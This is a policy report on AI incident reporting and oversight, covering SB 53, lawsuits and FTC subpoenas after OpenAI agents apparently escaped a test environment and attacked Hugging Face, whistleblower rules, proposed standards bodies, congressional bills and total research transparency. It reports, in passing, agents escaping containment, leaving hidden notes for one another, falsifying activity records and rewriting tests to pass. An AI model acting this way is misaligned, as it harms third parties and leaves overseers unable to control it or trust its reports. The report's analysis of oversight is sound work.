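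*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped public tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

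SB 53 excuses some false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that breaks its own framework. If a court read the rule differently from OpenAI, the company's belief that it was complying would therefore not by itself excuse a violation. Only California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for these penalties, and his office would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

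The dispute also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A developer can now face a penalty for missing a safeguard it promised at a particular threshold, but it is much harder to prove that it broke a promise to take "appropriate measures". New York's requirement for detail may help, depending on how strictly the state's new office enforces it.

California Attorney General Bonta investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. He served the company with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it in November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

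In its caption, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still form part of the case. The older laws are also more useful to a prosecutor who wants a company to change its behaviour, because they let a court order changes, whereas SB 53, apart from its chapter on whistleblowers, provides only for financial penalties.

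The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, an internal alert on 19 July led staff to the agents. The difference could matter because SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. Outsiders can't use public-records law to find out whether OpenAI reported the attack.

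Other states had to rely on general powers. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office describes a group of 15 states that demanded information about the same attack. Only three states had passed a law like SB 53 by July, so at least 12 of the 15 probably had no specific reporting duty to invoke.

Enforcement also requires expertise that prosecutors may lack. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, report that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Without such staff, an Attorney General would struggle to judge whether a substitute test for autonomy was reasonable.

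The best-known filing under the European rules is OpenAI's report to the Commission on the wiki incident. OpenAI filed it even though the event did not clearly fit any of the Act's categories, which suggests that the wider European definition, the larger fines or both encourage companies to report doubtful cases. But the public learned about the wiki from Reuters, not from the filing.

### The FTC's older power

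The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers without any law on frontier models. Since 1938 it has had the power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) noted reports at the end of September 2026 that the inquiry was about to escalate. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

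The FTC can ask for records about a model of any size, and about events that don't meet a state's definition of an incident. It could compare a company's public statements about safety with its internal records, which readers of a system card can't do. But it chooses when to investigate, and it generally keeps the documents confidential unless it brings a case. Its inquiry began after the year's incidents had started, while a reporting law is supposed to alert officials before anyone else has noticed a problem.

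### Employees who speak up

Some of what the public knows about developers comes from their staff. In June 2024, current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They criticised companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about AI's risks, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the bill that Newsom later vetoed. Weeks before the letter, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then abandoned the practice.

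The letter asked companies to allow criticism, to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. SB 53 turned part of this into law. A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

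Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employees monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. That could help when managers fail to pass a warning upwards, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. But because directors may see the reports only once a quarter, they could still learn of a problem too late.

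SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than the protection proposed in the letter. It covers employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors. An engineer who works on product features would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't cover talking to journalists, so the people who told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks could not have counted on it to protect their jobs.

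Illinois protects employees more broadly. It passed a section much like California's and also amended its general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against any employee who discloses a violation of the new AI act in good faith. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so a court might extend it to an employee who spoke to a newspaper. New York left whistleblower protections out of the RAISE Act, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report illegal or dangerous practices to a supervisor or public body.

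The European Union's whistleblower rules also cover contractors, and since August 2026 they have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They protect people who go public if officials fail to act on a report or if the public is in imminent danger. This comes closest to what the letter requested, but the protection depends on a breach of the Act, and much of the misbehaviour that staff see may not breach it.

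### Who learns from a confidential report?

Confidential reports don't reach customers or rival developers, who could both use the information. A state official who reads that one company's agents have learned to falsify their activity records can investigate that company, but can rarely fix how another company trains its model.

Defenders of confidentiality reply that companies tell officials more when they know the details will stay private. The California Legislature also argued that publishing a report could threaten the public or interfere with the response to an incident. Voluntary reviews offer some support for the first argument. Four developers showed METR raw reasoning traces that they would not have published, and Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was more informative than its public one.

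The argument for confidentiality is weaker for the reports these laws require than for detailed evidence. California's reporting form asks for the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A company can usually write such a statement without revealing its training methods or a weakness it hasn't fixed. When it can't, officials could redact the sensitive part, as companies already do in their published frameworks, or delay publication until the weakness is fixed.

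NASA's handling of pilots' reports shows that a government body can share the lessons from reports while keeping its sources confidential. The states' annual totals would also keep AI companies' identities secret, but an engineer at another lab could not learn from a total what to look for. New York's new office could probably share more useful information without new legislation, because the RAISE Act specifically allows it to consider publication requirements for information gathered after a critical safety incident.

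## What new rules and bodies are proposed for sharing safety information?

New York's office could share more safety information under its existing powers, but most other proposals would need a new database, agreement or law. These range from a voluntary list of incidents to a deal for the United States and China to open their AI research to each other. The notes that OpenAI's agents began leaving one another in May 2026 are a useful test case for these proposals, because the public did not hear about them until August.

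### Incident databases and clearing houses

A shared record of past failures would require the least from developers, and one already exists for harm that reaches the public. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports by 2024, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, but it covers only tangible harm from systems in use, not near misses or weaknesses caught in time. Contributing to this public database is voluntary, so the agents' notes could not have appeared there while OpenAI kept quiet about them.

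A clearing house would collect reports from developers and pass edited versions to its members. American banks have run one for cyberattacks since 1999, and its members can warn each other anonymously. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, proposed a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The proposal was about security threats, so the centre would be better suited to reports of stolen passwords than to reports of models that rewrite tests.

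A clearing house for reports of AI misbehaviour would also have to decide which reports matter. An outsider might have ignored a two-line report about agents leaving notes, since even OpenAI's leaders missed the importance of the message board in July. The staff would need enough technical skill to know when to ask for more detail. Companies would still have the most reason to withhold their most embarrassing findings.

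### Reports that officials would pass on

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, several of whose ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, proposes that developers report to government and that some of the information then reach their rivals. Officials, participating developers and independent experts would all see information about risks and harms, including near misses and test results, and about mitigations, such as monitoring and alignment methods. Only officials would see information about how a company builds its models, including their architecture, training data and reward functions.

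The model in the invented example learned to rewrite tests because its reward depended only on passing them. Rivals would hear about the tampering because it counts as a near miss. But the reward function that caused it belongs to the group of information that only officials see, so rivals might not learn the cause, which is the most useful part of the warning. The paper acknowledges that its groups overlap and does not draw a precise line between them. An official could still tell other developers to check for rewards of this kind without sharing any code.

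Developers would receive information only if they contributed some. This gives them a reason to take part, as the earlier example with three developers showed, but a company might qualify by reporting trivial faults. Exclusion can also hurt people who had no say in it, because a developer that never hears about a fault will go on selling models that have it. Officials would do better to warn every developer about faults that could injure people outside the industry.

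When the paper came out, an executive order from President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State and European laws have since adopted only part of the paper's proposal. Officials receive some incident reports but don't have to warn other developers.

### Legal permission to cooperate

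Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Bob Latta have sponsored a House version of the bill from Senators Schiff and Banks to protect cooperation on AI threats. The House version would let developers and other interested groups share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, according to Whitesides's office. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption. Participants would hold the information themselves and would not have to share it with one another or the public.

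In the earlier example, a developer lost 3 units by sharing a finding and got 1 back. If its rivals promised nothing in return, sharing would be worthwhile only if the exemption removed more than 2 of those 3 units. The exemption reduces only the legal risk, so it would change the decision only if fear of lawsuits made up more than two-thirds of the loss.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

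If OpenAI had made this promise before May, it could have decided that agents leaving notes was not a serious incident because nobody had been hurt. Even if it had considered the incident serious, it could have waited until August to send an alert without missing a deadline. Google trains some of the strongest models but is outside the agreement, so it could only have hoped for a warning through the Frontier Model Forum.

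### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write more specific rules themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information reported the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

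The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

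SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, explain how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The companies have not said who would receive the incident reports or whether the public would see any of them.

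The choice of leaders could create conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, although the group had not yet approached everyone on it. If she accepted, she would be advising the organisation that decides which evaluators are qualified.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. FINRA can fine brokers, expel them from the industry and publish their disciplinary records. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most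 of its rules. Without these features, SAFA would resemble FINRA mainly in that firms would write the rules for their own industry.

Many critics think companies should not have that job. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to the Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for government standards and compulsory, independent audits. Other critics fear that SAFA would keep competitors out, especially developers of open-weight models. SAFA would define which models count as frontier, and its first round of assessments is expected to leave out Meta and many open-weight developers.

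Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which *Politico* published in October, gives some support to the first objection. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. This is one commentator's reading, but other safety advocates also criticised the draft.

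A common rule under SAFA would remove OpenAI's excuse that no industry standard covered events like the wiki incident, and SAFA could start work sooner than a new federal agency. But its value would depend heavily on how it defined an incident, and the companies that write the definition would also have to report under it. A public body could reduce this conflict of interest by approving the definition and receiving copies of the reports.

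The heads of the three companies have all published plans that go further than SAFA. Each wants independent testers to examine models before release and a single body to have the power to certify compliance and restrict access, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. They disagree about how much power the federal government should have.

### Four bills in Congress

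Federal bills would replace companies' promises with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how three of the four bills below would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The fourth, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would put the Energy Department in charge.

| Bill | Who would inspect models | Main powers | Status in early December 2026 |
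|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Officials could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Put forward by Rep. Lori Trahan, without a Republican partner |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before each release | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Officials could set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
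| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Developers could not deploy a model without complying | Introduced in 2025, not passed |

Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In a press release from Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the bill, called the break-in "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill required model cards, safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

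The July text would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, says that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident did not require harm. The bill would therefore have been more likely than the state laws to cover the hypothetical break-in that cost its victim $300,000. It would also have created a public register of large frontier developers and required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the companies they audit. The post criticises the bill because officials could see a lot but "still only act on large events".

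Obernolte's version aimed for uniform national rules so that companies wouldn't have to follow different laws in each state. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, as do MONITOR and SAFE. Obernolte has not formally sponsored the revision, but Trahan says the two are still talking.

SAFE would give the government the closest view of a developer's work. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and public deployment. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was taking a test at the time, which might not legally count as deployment, so this requirement might not have covered it. But officials working inside OpenAI under SAFE might have seen the monitoring alert of 27 June or heard from staff about the agents' notes.

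CAISI could also make companies set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". To enforce these limits, it would need the kind of figures on research speed that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability could discourage staff from writing down what they find, but having government evaluators on site would make it harder to avoid leaving a record.

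The bill's sponsors want it to set minimum rules that states can exceed. Representative Sara Jacobs says "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills but criticise its timetable. Officials could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be July 2028 if it became law in January 2027.

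Under MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, private verification organisations would see more of the evidence than officials would. This could ease companies' fears about handing trade secrets to the government, but it would make the organisations' independence much more important. Hashim and colleagues say that requiring approval before release, as MONITOR does, would in effect write the Trump administration's present approach into law. The White House is already adding to that approach through its SI Force, which has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

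The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would give the government more access to models than the other proposals, because the Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is used to protecting secrets, but thieves could also target the government's copy of the weights. Some of the tests would be classified, and the public would not see their results. Congress would get an analysis of trends, including any "scheming behaviors", as part of a plan for permanent oversight, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

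According to the security company ObjectSecurity, a developer that broke the rules would be fined at least $1 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 2% of its revenue. The ban on deploying the model would be a much stronger incentive to comply.

None of these bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but that none had reached the full House by 17 September. SAFE's sponsors released its draft text only on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

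Even the strictest of the bills might leave other developers uninformed. Neither the sponsors' announcement of SAFE nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills mentions any duty on officials to share one company's findings with the others.

### A global framework

National laws also leave out developers in other countries. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight.

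Guterres cannot compel any government to take part, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to work toward the deadline. His call leaves governments to decide who would hold developers' information and who could see it. They would probably agree most easily on a common incident report. Independent oversight would be much harder to agree on, because inspectors would need access to companies that the United States and China treat as strategic assets.

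### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published the most demanding proposal, *Plan A*. To handle superintelligence, *Plan A* recommends that the United States regulate frontier AI jointly with China, so that each country could take time over safety without fearing that the other would cut corners and race ahead.

The plan calls for "total research transparency", which *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes as a rule that everyone can see anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and can run any experiment an AI researcher can run. The plan would keep the weights secure, even from the researchers themselves, and would protect customers' data and a small amount of other sensitive information. If one party disliked something another was doing, they would discuss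 it and might agree to ban it.

Cotra's support for the idea comes partly from working on METR's Frontier Risk Report. METR had to justify each question to the four companies by showing an obvious link to misalignment. It could ask whether their models reasoned in internal numbers instead of text, and all four said they did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its whole training process, which might have revealed dangers nobody at METR had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the information, and when they could talk to other experts, they heard many new considerations.

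Under total transparency, outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts would matter. Cotra also expects rules to become easier to enforce, because anyone could check whether a company was following them. Researchers at rival companies would be especially good at spotting violations and have a strong incentive to report them. A company would also find it much harder to secretly train a model to serve the company's own interests while governments or armies depended on that model.

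With access to the transcripts, rivals could have read the OpenAI agents' notes in May if somebody had been looking. Developers hold so many transcripts that access would not guarantee that anyone noticed the right one, but many more people could search.

Letting anyone run experiments creates a more serious problem, because the plan, as Cotra describes it, includes fine-tuning experiments, which could remove a model's safeguards. Somebody would have to screen these experiments, or people could use them to get help with a biological weapon without having the model's weights. The two governments would also need a way to detect secret laboratories, because openness about declared research doesn't reveal hidden projects.

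Companies would have less reason to pay for a discovery if every competitor could read about it the same day. Progress would slow, which the plan's supporters might welcome but shareholders would not. Cotra calls the proposal "a very tall order" because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China.

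Cotra therefore expects the world to settle for a narrower system of outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. Cotra is most hopeful about embedding these auditors in the companies. Cotra thinks such a system could achieve a lot, but that anything short of total transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems are trustworthy.
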